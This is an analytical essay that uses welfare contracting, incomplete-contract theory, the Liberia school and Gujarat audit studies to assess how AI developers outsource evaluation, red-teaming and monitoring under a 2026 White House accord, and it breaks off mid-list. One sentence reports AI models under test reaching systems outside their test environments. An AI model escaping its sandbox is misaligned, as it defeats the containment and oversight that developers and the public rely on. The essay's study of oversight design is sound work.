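# What government-funded welfare contracting suggests for contracting out AI safety work

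## The welfare model and its counterpart in AI safety

Compassionate conservatism is an American political doctrine under which government funds help for the poor but leaves charities, congregations and firms to provide it. George W. Bush made it a theme of his 2000 presidential campaign, and parts of it became federal policy. The doctrine uses moral and religious language, but it contains a theory of delegation, in which one body keeps responsibility for a task and pays for or requires it while another carries it out. The body that commissions the work is the purchaser, and the charity, firm or institute that does it is the provider.

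Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, now also delegate some of their safety work to outsiders, who test models, attack them to find faults and check whether the companies' own safeguards work. In September 2026, six technology companies signed an accord with the White House that commits each of them to use an independent auditor or evaluator. Welfare agencies have spent decades buying work that is hard to specify and measure, so their record can help identify problems that AI purchasers may face. How far that record applies depends on who pays, who does the work and who receives the service.

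### Compassionate conservatism as a theory of delegation

Doug Wead, a writer and later an aide to George H. W. Bush, gave a speech called "The Compassionate Conservative" in 1979. The argument behind the later policy owed more to Marvin Olasky, a journalism professor at the University of Texas, and to his 1992 history of American charity, *The Tragedy of American Compassion*. Olasky argued that the private charities of the nineteenth century had often served the poor better than the welfare state that followed. Each volunteer took on a few families and got to know them. The volunteers looked for relatives who could help, expected some work from people able to do it, and withheld aid they thought would do harm. They also cared about the souls of the people they helped, which Olasky thought affected whether those people changed their lives. An official who pays a fixed benefit to everyone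 who meets written criteria can do little of this.

Critics disliked the moral Olasky drew from his history, and the economist Paul Krugman read him as blaming poverty on the poor and on social workers. Bush's version relied less on that history, because it kept public funding and changed who did the work rather than returning the poor to private charity. Bush credited Lyndon Johnson's War on Poverty with "noble intentions and some enduring successes", including basic health care for poor families, but faulted it for making many recipients dependent and turning too many citizens into bystanders.

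In Indianapolis on 22 July 1999, in what he later called "my first major policy speech as a candidate", Bush said that wherever his administration saw a responsibility to help people, it would turn first to religious organisations, charities and community groups. A campaign policy paper, which Beliefnet (2000) published, said government should "energize private action, not control it". It proposed distributing money through contracts, grants or certificates, and letting any organisation, religious or secular, compete for it. Groups that took the money should be able to keep their spiritual mission, but nobody should have to enter a religious programme, and a secular alternative should exist for people who wanted one. The campaign put the cost at about $8 billion in the first year and $38 billion over five, including new tax breaks for giving as well as support for providers.

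The first argument for delegating in this way is local knowledge. A congregation in a poor neighbourhood often knows which families are in trouble and why, and people there may trust it more than they trust a federal office. Its members can also give a person more attention than a busy caseworker can. In *Rallying the Armies of Compassion*, the blueprint issued in the first days of the new administration, Bush wrote of groups that offer "guidance and friendship as well as a meal or training". Using many providers also allows different approaches, which is useful when nobody knows the best way to treat addiction or keep released prisoners out of jail.

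Bush also wanted federal agencies to judge providers by what they achieved, and in the blueprint he complained about bureaucracies that "too often prize process over performance". His schools policy followed the same model, in which the purchaser sets and measures the result and the provider picks the method. In *President Highlights Compassionate Conservative Agenda*, Bush (2002) told a Cleveland audience that Washington should not tell the city how to run its schools, but that a district taking federal money had to show whether its children were learning.

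These are reasonable arguments, and Bush did not oversell all of them. The blueprint acknowledges that some religious and grassroots groups are less effective than others and that charities cannot replace government. The campaign had weaker evidence that religious providers were better than secular ones. It cited research in which poor inner-city youths who attended church were about half as likely as otherwise comparable youths to drop out of school, use drugs or commit crimes. That finding is about churchgoing, so it gives an agency little basis for judging whether a church working under contract will do better than a secular charity with the same clients. The campaign also showcased InnerChange, a Bible-based programme for Texas prisoners nearing release, but acknowledged that it was still too early to measure the programme's effect. The campaign therefore had a much stronger case for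 letting religious groups compete for contracts than for claiming that they would win on merit.

The campaign expected competition to "spur innovation and better results", but it also conceded that the social marketplace has no "invisible hand" to spread good ideas. In an ordinary market, the customer who pays for a product also uses it, and goes elsewhere if it is bad. In welfare contracting, the agency pays for services, such as job training, that clients use. Competition for a contract therefore rewards whoever best satisfies the agency, which helps clients only to the extent that the agency can tell good service from bad.

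### Charitable choice and the White House office

Congress had enacted the core of the idea three years before the Indianapolis speech. Section 104 of the 1996 welfare reform law, known as charitable choice, lets religious groups compete for welfare contracts while keeping their religious character. It first covered Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, the cash-aid programme the law created. Congress later applied similar rules to community services grants and, in 2000, to federal money for treating addiction.

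Under the rule, a religious provider keeps control over how it defines, practises and expresses its beliefs. Federal and state officials may not require it to change its internal governance or remove religious art, scripture or symbols as a condition of the contract. In return, the provider may not turn clients away because of their religion or because they refuse to take part in a religious practice, and it may not spend direct government funding on worship, religious instruction or attempts to convert people. A client who objects to the provider's religious character has a right to help from another provider.

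Government funded religious charities long before charitable choice. The Heritage Foundation's *Next Steps for the President's Faith-Based Initiative* names Catholic Charities, Lutheran Social Services and the Jewish federations among the groups with federal funding, and traces the practice back through much of the country's history. Such large charities commonly ran their publicly funded work through separate and mostly secular agencies. Charitable choice also let small congregations compete, bidding in their own name and keeping their religious symbols on display. Bush wrote in the blueprint that the federal role "must move beyond funding traditional non-governmental organizations".

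The barriers that the campaign wanted to remove included a rule that only schools could compete for money from the 21st Century Community Learning Centers, one of the largest federal sources of after-school funding. The Clinton administration had proposed opening a tenth of that money to other bidders, and Bush proposed opening all of it. Another barrier was in the federal community development grant programme, whose rules generally barred "primarily religious entities" from receiving aid even for secular activities.

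Some of the terms that Bush wanted to loosen also protected clients. As governor of Texas, he had signed a law that exempted religious drug-treatment programmes from state licensing if they offered no medical care, and his campaign counted 38 such programmes that had opened since. Licensing is one of the few checks on bad providers, though it can also shut out good ones that lack the usual credentials.

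On 29 January 2001, nine days after taking office, Bush signed two executive orders creating the White House Office of Faith-Based and Community Initiatives and matching centres in the departments of health, housing, justice, labour and education. The office's job was to find federal rules that excluded religious and grassroots groups, propose changes and coordinate new programmes. The departments continued to do the purchasing. At the signing Bush also stated a limit: "We will not fund the religious activities of any group".

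The plan's contracting side fared better than its tax breaks for giving. Fix Homelessness, a site sympathetic to Bush, reports that David Kuo, a former official of the faith-based office, thought Bush's tax cut "was brutal on the charities" the administration had promised to help.

### What AI developers hand to outsiders

Most of the AI safety work that outsiders do is evaluation, red-teaming or monitoring. Evaluation is structured testing of what a model can do, what it tends to do and what its safeguards prevent. An evaluator might give a model a practice network to break into and record how far it gets. Red-teamers try to make a model or its safeguards fail so the developer can fix the faults. Monitoring is ongoing observation of AI systems for signs of harm, during training or use.

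Developers have used outsiders for some of this for years. Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI engaged more than 50 outside experts to probe the model, according to its technical report. METR, a research nonprofit, has evaluated models from several developers. Auditing and security firms have since entered the field with different skills. Desai (2026), who heads one such firm, writes in *Schellman CEO* that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers might use them, while assurance professionals know how to examine governance, internal controls and the evidence behind a company's claims. Neither background qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. A recent product from the AICPA, the professional body of American accountants, and AIUC, which certifies AI systems, tries to combine the two by pairing a standard examination of a company's security controls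 with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.

A safety contractor does safety work for a developer and reports to it. A third-party auditor checks the developer's systems or claims for the benefit of others as well, such as customers, regulators and the public. Both can run the same test on the same model, but they have different duties. Suppose a red-teaming firm finds a way to get bioweapons advice out of a model and tells the developer, which fixes the flaw. A firm hired as a safety contractor has then done its job, even if nobody else ever hears about the flaw. An auditor would still have to tell the people who rely on its report how well the safeguards held up.

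The distinction matters in practice when one firm takes on both roles for the same client. If a firm assesses safety controls that it helped a developer design, it is judging its own work, and Desai argues that its objectivity deserves scrutiny.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his preferred name for AI) with leaders of six technology companies: Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), Nvidia (Jensen Huang), OpenAI (Greg Brockman) and xAI (Elon Musk). The signing followed a run of accidents. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which models under test reached systems outside their test environments.

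The text is about a page long and commits each company to "four layers of controls and audits", which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes one by one:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well they are aligned, during training and in use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
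- An internal team makes sure that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them.

Only the third layer is delegation to an outside provider. The internal team and the board committee are part of the company, even if the committee's members are independent.

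The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The signatories interpreted it differently from one another and from the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

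The September text had no dates. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and agreed on some dates, which The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports from a White House statement. (The statement lists SpaceX, another Musk company, instead of xAI, which the accord listed.) By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its technical controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim to" have the independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

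The order of these dates is awkward because the companies are to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards for the controls are due. An auditor could use the month to learn the systems, but it could also end up helping to write the standards it will later apply, which would make it both contractor and auditor.

The wording could also cause confusion. In September, the outside body was to assess whether the controls worked. In December, the companies committed to setting up an internal team and engaging an outside auditor "to monitor model safety", which can be read as asking the auditor to monitor the models continuously. A firm that did that monitoring would be badly placed to check whether it was done well.

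In Section 104, Congress specified in 1996 what a provider could keep, what it could not buy with public money and what its clients could demand. By contrast, the signatories of the accord specified almost nothing about providers. Desai observes that they did not define who qualifies to conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter entry requirements, but nothing in the reported terms of the accord fills the gap she describes.

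### The purchaser-provider problem

Anyone who pays someone else to do a job faces what economists call the principal-agent problem. In contracting, where it is called the purchaser-provider problem, the purchaser and the provider want different things, and one of them, usually the provider, knows more about the work.

A county might pay a charity to help unemployed parents find jobs. The county wants lasting jobs at a low price. The charity may want the same, but it also has to pay its staff and win the next contract. Its caseworkers know how long they spent with each parent and whether a job is likely to last, while the county sees an invoice and a quarterly report.

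Neither different goals nor unequal information does much damage alone. If the charity wanted exactly what the county wants, its extra knowledge would only help, and that knowledge is a large part of the reason for hiring it. If the county could see everything, it could refuse to pay for poor work. When both conditions are present, a provider can deliver less than it promised and the purchaser may never find out. The same problem arises before the contract begins, since every bidder claims to be competent and the purchaser cannot easily tell which of them are.

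Compassionate conservatism addressed both halves of the problem. In the blueprint, Bush proposed "steering resources to the effective and to the inspired". Choosing inspired providers narrows the difference in aims, because a congregation that would feed the hungry without a contract has less reason to cheat on one. Finding out which providers are effective narrows the difference in knowledge.

A developer that hires red-teamers faces the usual form of this problem. It can verify any fault they report by repeating the attack, but it cannot verify that they looked hard. A short list of faults may mean that the model is robust or that the red-teamers put in little effort. The two sides at least want roughly the same thing, since a developer that learns of a fault early can fix it before someone else finds it.

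### Who pays, and who is inspected

The picture changes when the developer hires an auditor. The table sets that case beside three others.

| Arrangement | Funder | Provider | Person served or inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare contract | Government agency | Charity, congregation or firm | A person in need, whom the provider serves |
| Developer hires red-teamers | Developer | Safety contractor | The developer, which the provider serves by attacking its model |
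| Developer hires its auditor | Developer | Third-party auditor | The developer, which the provider inspects |
| Regulator hires an auditor | Regulator | Third-party auditor | The developer, which the provider inspects |

A welfare agency pays a charity to help other people, whereas a developer that hires its own auditor pays for a judgement on itself. The agency loses if it picks a bad charity, because its clients stay out of work and its programme fails. A developer may gain from picking a lax auditor, at least until something goes wrong, because it gets a clean report with less trouble.

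Both parts of the purchaser-provider problem change when a developer hires an auditor. The purchaser now has the advantage in knowledge, because the developer knows far more about its models and controls than the auditor does. Their aims may also align too closely, since the developer wants a favourable report and the auditor wants next year's contract. Shared aims protect a charity's clients, but in an audit they can hurt the customers, regulators and members of the public who rely on the report, none of whom signed the contract or can see how the work was done. Bush's preference for providers who already share the purchaser's goals would therefore be poor advice for choosing an auditor.

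The contrast is not absolute. Welfare agencies can also be tempted to accept a flattering report from a provider, because they answer to legislatures and want to show good results. And a developer can have sound commercial reasons to want a strict auditor, because a strict audit gives business customers more reason to trust its models. That incentive works only if customers can tell a strict audit from an easy one. The accord sets no minimum qualifications and no common method, so for now a careful developer would pay more for a strict audit and have trouble proving that it had bought one.

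An auditor hired by a regulator comes closest to the welfare model, since the funder, provider and recipient are all separate. But a jobless parent usually wants the help and can tell the county if the caseworker never turned up, whereas a developer may prefer that the auditor see less. The regulator cannot count on the developer to complain that an audit was too lenient.

No company promised such an arrangement in September. The signatories wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A law that only codified those steps would require the external audit, but each developer would still hire its own auditor.

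## Deciding which work to hand over

A law requiring outside audits would not settle how much safety work a developer should give to outsiders. Governments face the same choice over prisons, schools and refuse collection. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) gives an influential account of that choice, based on incomplete contracts, which cannot specify every aspect of quality in a form a court could enforce. If a purchaser could write down everything it wanted, it could get the same service from an employee as from a contractor. Real purchasers cannot do this, so it matters who decides whatever the contract leaves out.

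### Why a private owner cuts too deeply

Hart and colleagues imagine a facility such as a prison, a manager who runs it and a government that pays. The two sides agree on a basic service and a price. The manager can then put effort into two kinds of change:

- Effort e goes into cutting costs. It saves c(e), but it lowers the quality of the service by an amount worth b(e).
- Effort i goes into improving quality. It produces a gain worth β(i), after the cost of making the improvement.

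Each unit of effort costs the manager one unit of money. Neither change breaks the contract. For example, a manager who replaces experienced guards with cheaper ones may still supply as many guards as the contract requires. Both sides can see the change, but neither can prove its effect to a court, so they cannot make payment depend on it.

The best outcome for society maximises c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i. Cost-cutting should therefore continue until c′(e) − b′(e) = 1, and quality improvement until β′(i) = 1. At those points, the last unit of effort produces a benefit equal to the effort itself.

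A private owner controls the facility and can cut costs without asking anyone. The owner keeps the whole saving, while the government, which stands for the public in the model, bears the whole loss of quality. The owner gains from improving quality only if the government agrees to pay more, and Hart and colleagues assume that the two sides split that gain equally. The owner therefore maximises c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i, which gives c′(e) = 1 and ½β′(i) = 1.

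The owner ignores the damage b(e) when deciding how much to cut costs. A government that foresees the damage can offer a lower price at the start, but the owner receives that price however much it cuts, so the discount does not change its behaviour. The owner cuts costs too much and improves quality too little.

A public employee needs the government's approval for either change. The two bargain over the net gain, c(e) − b(e) + β(i), so damage to quality now counts against a cost cut. But the employee has little reason to look for improvements of any kind, because the government can get part of the gain by having someone else carry out the idea, and it takes half of the rest. If λ is the fraction of the gain that depends on keeping this particular employee, the employee gets λ/2 of the gain. The conditions become (λ/2)(c′(e) − b′(e)) = 1 and (λ/2)β′(i) = 1, and both kinds of effort fall short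 of the ideal.

Economists have questioned the assumption that public managers are easier to replace than private ones. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* instead attributes public managers' weak incentives to looser budgets. Under either explanation, public employees try less hard than private owners, who put some of their effort into the wrong things.

### A worked example

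Let c(e) = 4√e, β(i) = 4√i, and λ = 1/2, so that a public employee captures a quarter of any gain.

For the private owner, c′(e) = 2/√e = 1 gives e = 4, and ½β′(i) = 1/√i = 1 gives i = 1. For the public employee, ¼ × 2/√i = 1 gives i = ¼. The employee cuts less when cutting does more damage. If b(e) = 3√e, the net gain from a cut is √e, and the employee chooses e = 1/64. If b(e) = √e, the net gain is 3√e, and the employee chooses e = 9/64.

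| Damage from cuts | Delivery | Saving c | Quality lost b | Quality gained β | Effort e + i | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 3√e | Private | 8.00 | 6.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| b = 3√e | Public | 0.50 | 0.38 | 2.00 | 0.27 | 1.86 |
| b = √e | Private | 8.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| b = √e | Public | 1.50 | 0.38 | 2.00 | 0.39 | 2.73 |

(Hart and colleagues assume that damage rises at a constant or increasing rate, which a square root does not. The example still works because the net gain from cutting has diminishing returns.)

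The private owner makes the same choices in both cases, saving 8 and spending 4 units of effort to do so, whether the public loses 6 or 2 in quality. Cost-cutting therefore leaves society 2 worse off when the loss is 6 and 2 better off when it is 2. The employee hardly cuts when the damage is high, and so does little harm, but also gains little when cuts are nearly harmless. The private owner is ahead on quality improvement by 1.25 in both cases.

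In this example, the two arrangements break even when each dollar saved destroys about 63 cents' worth of quality. The private owner's energy outweighs the public employee's caution only when the loss is smaller than that.

Hart and colleagues sort real services the same way. Refuse collection suits contractors because a cheaper crew does little harm. Weapons manufacture also suits them, even though cutting corners could be disastrous, because the government can write performance requirements and test the weapon against them, and private firms have strong reasons to invent better weapons. Prisons are a harder case because, although a contract can fix the number of meals and the calories in them, it is difficult to write down when a guard may use force. The American Correctional Association had 463 standards for adult prisons, and many required a prison to have a written policy without specifying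 what the policy should contain.

Private prisons were perhaps 10 percent cheaper, largely because they paid guards less. Evidence on quality was thin. Over fifteen months, a private prison in Tennessee reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, against 21 and 51 at two comparable state prisons, though the state cautioned that the prisons might have reported injuries differently. At an immigration detention centre in New Jersey, the contract specified the types of workers that the operator, ESMOR, should hire, but ESMOR still hired people who had previously guarded goods in warehouses. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

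ESMOR also broke the training terms of its contract outright, and the immigration service did not do all it could to enforce them. A well-drafted contract is not enough if the purchaser lacks the will or the staff to enforce it.

### Whether non-profit status helps

Compassionate conservatives wanted to give much of the work to charities. The economic case for doing so begins with Henry Hansmann, a legal scholar who argued that non-profits flourish where buyers cannot easily observe what they are paying for. He called this situation contract failure. *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status* gives the example of a donor who pays for famine relief in a foreign country and cannot check whether the food arrived. A non-profit may not distribute profits to the people who control it, so they have less to gain from keeping the money. The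 case therefore does not depend on charities employing better people.

Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) modelled this in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*. In their model, a founder is paid first and chooses the quality afterwards. Poor quality saves money but harms the founder's reputation or troubles their conscience. The owner of an ordinary firm can pocket the savings, while the founder of a non-profit can only spend them on perks such as better offices or longer holidays, which are worth less than cash.

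Suppose a drop in quality would harm either founder's reputation or conscience, that each considers this harm as bad as losing $100, and that a dollar of perquisites is worth 50 cents to the non-profit founder. The ordinary owner will spend up to $100 to prevent the drop. The non-profit founder will spend up to $200, because that money would otherwise go to perquisites worth only $100 to that founder. Non-profit status therefore weakens the incentive to cut quality, even if the founder's character is the same.

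But the ban on taking profits only strengthens an existing motive to provide good quality. If a founder loses nothing by providing poor quality, non-profit and for-profit founders alike will provide as little as they can get away with. The commitment also fails if a founder can collect the money as a non-profit and then convert to an ordinary company. American law restricts what happens to the profits in such conversions, but Glaeser and Shleifer acknowledge that some abuses occur.

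Later critics go further. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) argues that a manager who cannot take cash can still work less, and that poor work takes less effort as well as less money. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* accepts contract failure as part of the explanation for charities that serve donors, but not for non-profits that serve paying customers. Ghatak and Mueller (2010) cite work showing that for-profit firms may do better than non-profits in Glaeser and Shleifer's framework once reputation builds up.

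A non-profit AI evaluator funded by donations resembles Hansmann's famine charity. If it is funded by developers' fees instead, it has customers, and its non-profit status gives outsiders less assurance. In either case, that status is a reason to expect somewhat less corner-cutting, but it is a poor substitute for checking the work.

### Outsourced schools in Liberia

A randomised trial in Liberia tested several of these ideas. In 2016 the government hired eight private organisations, three companies and five non-profits, to manage 93 public primary schools. The schools had to remain free and could not select pupils by ability, and the teachers remained civil servants. In *Outsourcing Service Delivery in a Fragile State*, Romero, Sandefur and Sandholtz (2018) paired similar schools and randomly assigned one of each pair to a provider. They sampled pupils from registers that predated the programme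 and counted each pupil towards the original school, even if the pupil had since left. A provider therefore could not improve its measured results by removing weak pupils.

After one year, pupils in the outsourced schools scored 0.18 standard deviations higher in both English and mathematics than pupils in the comparison schools, a gain equal to roughly 60 percent of what a comparison pupil learned in a year. During spot checks, 40 percent of teachers in the comparison schools were at school, and the share was 20 percentage points higher in the outsourced schools.

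Some of the gain came from extra spending. Spending was meant to double from about $50 a pupil, but providers spent about $300 a pupil on average in the first year, much of which they raised themselves. Romero and colleagues estimated that better management and extra resources each explained about half of the improvement, though that split does not come from the randomised part of the study.

The contracts left room for harm. The largest provider, the company Bridge International Academies, had negotiated its own agreement outside the competitive process. It received lump sums, while other providers were paid per pupil, and the limits on removing teachers were only verbal. Bridge removed 74 percent of the teachers it inherited. It also removed pupils from schools with large classes, which was allowed because every provider could cap class sizes. Dismissed teachers either moved to other public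 schools or kept drawing a salary without working, so Bridge could improve its own schools partly by making others worse off. *Outsourcing Education* (2020), the published version of the study, reported that some providers had "engaged in unforeseen and potentially harmful behavior".

The results after three years were less encouraging. Romero and Sandefur (2019), in *Beyond Short-term Learning Gains*, found that the learning gains had levelled off at 0.16 standard deviations in English and 0.21 in mathematics. Pupils who had started in the outsourced schools were 3.3 percentage points more likely to have dropped out of education, from a base of about 15 percent. Bridge accounted for this effect too. At three sites that also had secondary schools, it had moved the secondary classrooms and teachers to primary classes, which effectively closed the secondary grades. The researchers could not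 tell whether this caused the dropouts or whether the cause was providers' stricter enforcement of a national rule that sent pregnant girls home.

Hart and colleagues' theory explains part of this. Test scores were the stated goal and rose, while much of the harm was to things the contracts did not protect. Rewarding providers for a measured target can make this worse. But the theory does not explain why other providers behaved so differently under a common contract. They had written permission to replace up to 40 percent of underperforming teachers, yet the study found no discernible effect on how many teachers left their schools. Several enrolled more pupils than the government paid them for. Romero and colleagues suggest that these organisations cared about different things, although the researchers could not separate the effect of Bridge itself from the effect of its unusual contract.

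Non-profit status was not a reliable sign of a better provider. Of the three providers that produced no learning gain, one was a company and two were non-profits, one of which never took control of its schools. More Than Me, a charity that raised scores, had concealed the extent of sexual abuse of pupils by its co-founder before the programme began. BRAC, another non-profit, did not raise test scores but was the only provider whose schools had a significant fall in pupils' reports of sex with teachers. Eight providers are far too few to estimate the effect of legal form, but a purchaser who relied on it would have learned little about which schools were safe.

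### Private equity in nursing homes

American nursing homes show what happens when the profit motive becomes stronger and customers have little power. Public programmes supply about 75 percent of an average home's revenue. Patients are often frail or confused and tend to go to the nearest home. Tradeoffs' *Private Equity's Impact on Nursing Home Quality* (2021) reports that ample earlier research found lower quality in for-profit homes than in non-profit ones. That comparison is hard to interpret because the two kinds of home may attract different patients.

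*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) is a narrower study of about 12,400 for-profit homes between 2000 and 2017. Private-equity firms bought 1,674 of them in 128 deals. These firms usually buy companies with borrowed money and aim to sell them at a profit within a few years, so the study compares strong, short-term profit incentives with more ordinary ones. It does not compare private homes with public ones.

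Gupta and colleagues tracked 4.2 million short-stay patients on Medicare, the federal health programme for older people, and compared each home before and after its purchase. Homes took in healthier patients after a buyout, which would make a simple comparison misleading, so the researchers corrected for this using how far patients lived from the homes. Living near a home that private equity has bought makes a patient more likely to go there but should have no other effect on the patient's health.

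With this correction, going to a private-equity home raised the chance of dying during the stay or in the following 90 days by 11 percent of the average rate. Without it, the increase was about 2 percent.

The homes' staffing fits the theory. Hours from nursing assistants, who do most of the daily work of moving, washing and talking to patients, fell by 3 percent per patient-day, while hours from registered nurses, who handle the more medical tasks, rose. Homes appeared to maintain quality for the sickest patients. Most of the harm fell on lower-risk patients, who may depend more on the assistants. Quality fell most in homes that relied more heavily on Medicare, where the payer was most removed from the patient.

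The 11 percent figure is an average, and some patients seem to have benefited slightly. The study also cannot show what private equity would do to homes that investors chose not to buy. Other research is more mixed. A study of five chains in Ohio found little evidence of decline, though it did not look at deaths. Another study found that private equity increased staffing where homes faced more competition and reduced it where they faced less. But competition helps only if somebody notices quality and acts on it, and studies have found that families respond weakly, if at all, to the government's published quality ratings for nursing homes.

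Together, the two studies suggest that outsourcing can improve a service, even in a country with a weak government, but that the purchaser should be most careful about the parts that neither the contract nor the customer protects.

### Sorting AI safety work

In AI safety, the parts that need the most protection are often the ones that are hardest to see. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes why developers bring in outsiders at all. The Forum is an industry body whose members include frontier developers, so its account is useful on what developers want from the work and less so on whether they should be the ones to decide how much of it to buy. It gives three reasons:

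- Confirmation: an outsider checks whether the developer ran its own tests properly and drew sound conclusions from them.
- Robustness: an outsider tests the model using different methods, or attacks its safeguards.
- Supplementation: an outsider brings expertise or staff that the developer lacks, such as biosecurity specialists.

Supplementation is a safety contractor's work. Confirmation and robustness are closer to a third-party auditor's work, though a developer can also buy them purely for its own use. The Frontier Model Forum holds that outside assessments should complement internal safety work, not replace it.

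These reasons do not determine which tasks are safe to contract out. The table sorts the tasks by the features that matter in the theory.

| Work | What a purchaser can specify and check | What depends on unseen diligence | Cost of a missed fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running a developer's tests | Model version, prompts, scoring and number of runs | Little, since another run can expose careless work | Usually small if the developer repeats the test before release |
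| Reviewing test methods and safety arguments | Documents covered and questions answered | Whether reviewers look for what the tests leave out | A weak test continues to give false comfort |
| Open-ended evaluation | Hours, risk areas and reporting | Effort spent drawing out everything the model can do | The developer may release a model more dangerous than it thinks |
| Red-teaming | Hours, targets and proof of each reported fault | How hard and how inventively people search | An attacker may find the fault first |
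| Monitoring | Coverage, response times and performance on planted incidents | Attention to unfamiliar warning signs | Harm may be complete before anyone responds |

Re-running a test is the closest of these tasks to refuse collection, because the purchaser can specify nearly all of it and a second provider can repeat it. However, the Forum notes that exact replication requires a near-identical model and complete records of the original test, and that a model's answers vary from one run to the next. These obstacles are mostly practical, and a contract can deal with many of them.

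Reviews of methods are harder to specify in a contract. A reviewer might ask whether a hacking exercise measures real offensive skill or only skill at puzzles. A contract can require the reviewer to consider that question, but it cannot ensure that the reviewer thinks of questions nobody has listed. The prison standards had a similar weakness. An AI auditor could confirm that a developer has a written procedure for every risk without discovering that one of them is useless.

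Open-ended evaluation and red-teaming depend even more on effort that the purchaser cannot see. If a job-training charity does careless work, its results look worse because fewer clients find jobs, but a careless red-teaming firm finds fewer faults, which makes the model look safer. Similarly, an evaluator that makes little effort to draw out a model's abilities will report a lower, more reassuring score. A safety provider can therefore cut costs in a way that makes its results more welcome to a developer hoping to release the model. The Forum says that the outcome of adversarial testing depends heavily on the testers' skill and creativity, and that the most dangerous attacks may be discovered only after release.

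Hart and colleagues assume that both sides can see the quality of the work, but a developer that receives a short list of faults often cannot tell how good the work was. They also assume that a cost cut never destroys more value than it saves. But skipping a few days of testing might save a provider thousands of dollars and leave in place a fault that does many times as much damage. Both differences make relying on a contractor riskier than the worked example suggests.

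However, there is also a strong case for contracting out red-teaming. New attack methods are valuable, and an outside firm that invents one can sell it to several developers, whereas the provider in Hart and colleagues' model has only one customer. Both b and β are large for red-teaming, as they are for schools and hospitals, where Hart and colleagues found no simple answer.

The choice is easier in AI safety than in welfare because a developer can hire an outside team to look for faults and still keep its own. Suppose the internal team misses 20 percent of serious faults and the outside team misses 30 percent. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 6 percent of the faults will get past both teams. More will get past teams that use the same methods, which is a good reason to hire outsiders who work differently. But if the developer halves its own team because it has hired outsiders, and the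 internal team then misses 40 percent, the share that gets past both doubles to 12 percent. For work that depends on diligence nobody can observe, outsiders are most useful as an addition to the internal team.

A missed fault also matters more when its effects can't be undone. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can patch a faulty safeguard or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, it can't recall other people's copies. A patch also can't recover dangerous instructions that a user has already copied, or reverse a break-in by an AI agent. Faults whose effects can't be undone are the strongest reason to have outsiders test a model before release, and also the strongest reason not to rely on a single provider's clean report.

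Monitoring raises this problem most sharply. Hart and colleagues give an extreme example to explain why governments do not privatise their nuclear arsenals. A government can dismiss a general as soon as it suspects treason, but it would have to wait for a private contractor to clearly breach its contract, which "might be too late". An outside firm can watch an AI system's activity and raise alarms, and the developer can test the firm by planting incidents. But the power to stop the system should not depend on first proving that the firm has failed to do its job.

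But keeping that power inside a developer differs from public provision in Hart and colleagues' model, where the employee answers to a government that they assume cares about the whole loss of quality. A developer's safety staff answer to a company that bears only part of the harm its models might do and loses revenue whenever it shuts one down. The company may therefore be too willing to let staff weaken a safeguard, and may refuse to let them stop a profitable model.

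## Who chooses and pays the outside body

An outside auditor can make it harder for a developer to ignore a danger in a profitable model, but not if the developer can replace an auditor whose findings it dislikes. In welfare contracting, the agency that chooses a provider usually also pays it. In an audit, one party can choose the auditor and another can pay it, and either power can give the audited company influence over the auditor. The best evidence on what happens when the company loses both powers comes from a pollution-control scheme in western India.

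### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered industrial plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, the court had the regulator recertify audit teams every two years, let it strike off auditors for false reports, and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row.

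These safeguards achieved little. Regulators, auditors and plants all told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013, *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*) that the audits were unreliable. Plants could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200) and reported paying 24,000 on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000, so auditors often cannot have taken all the readings they reported. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

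In 2009 the researchers and the regulator changed the rules for about half of the 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They picked these plants at random and left the rest under the old rules. The new scheme had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant. This covered the average cost of the work and left a modest profit.
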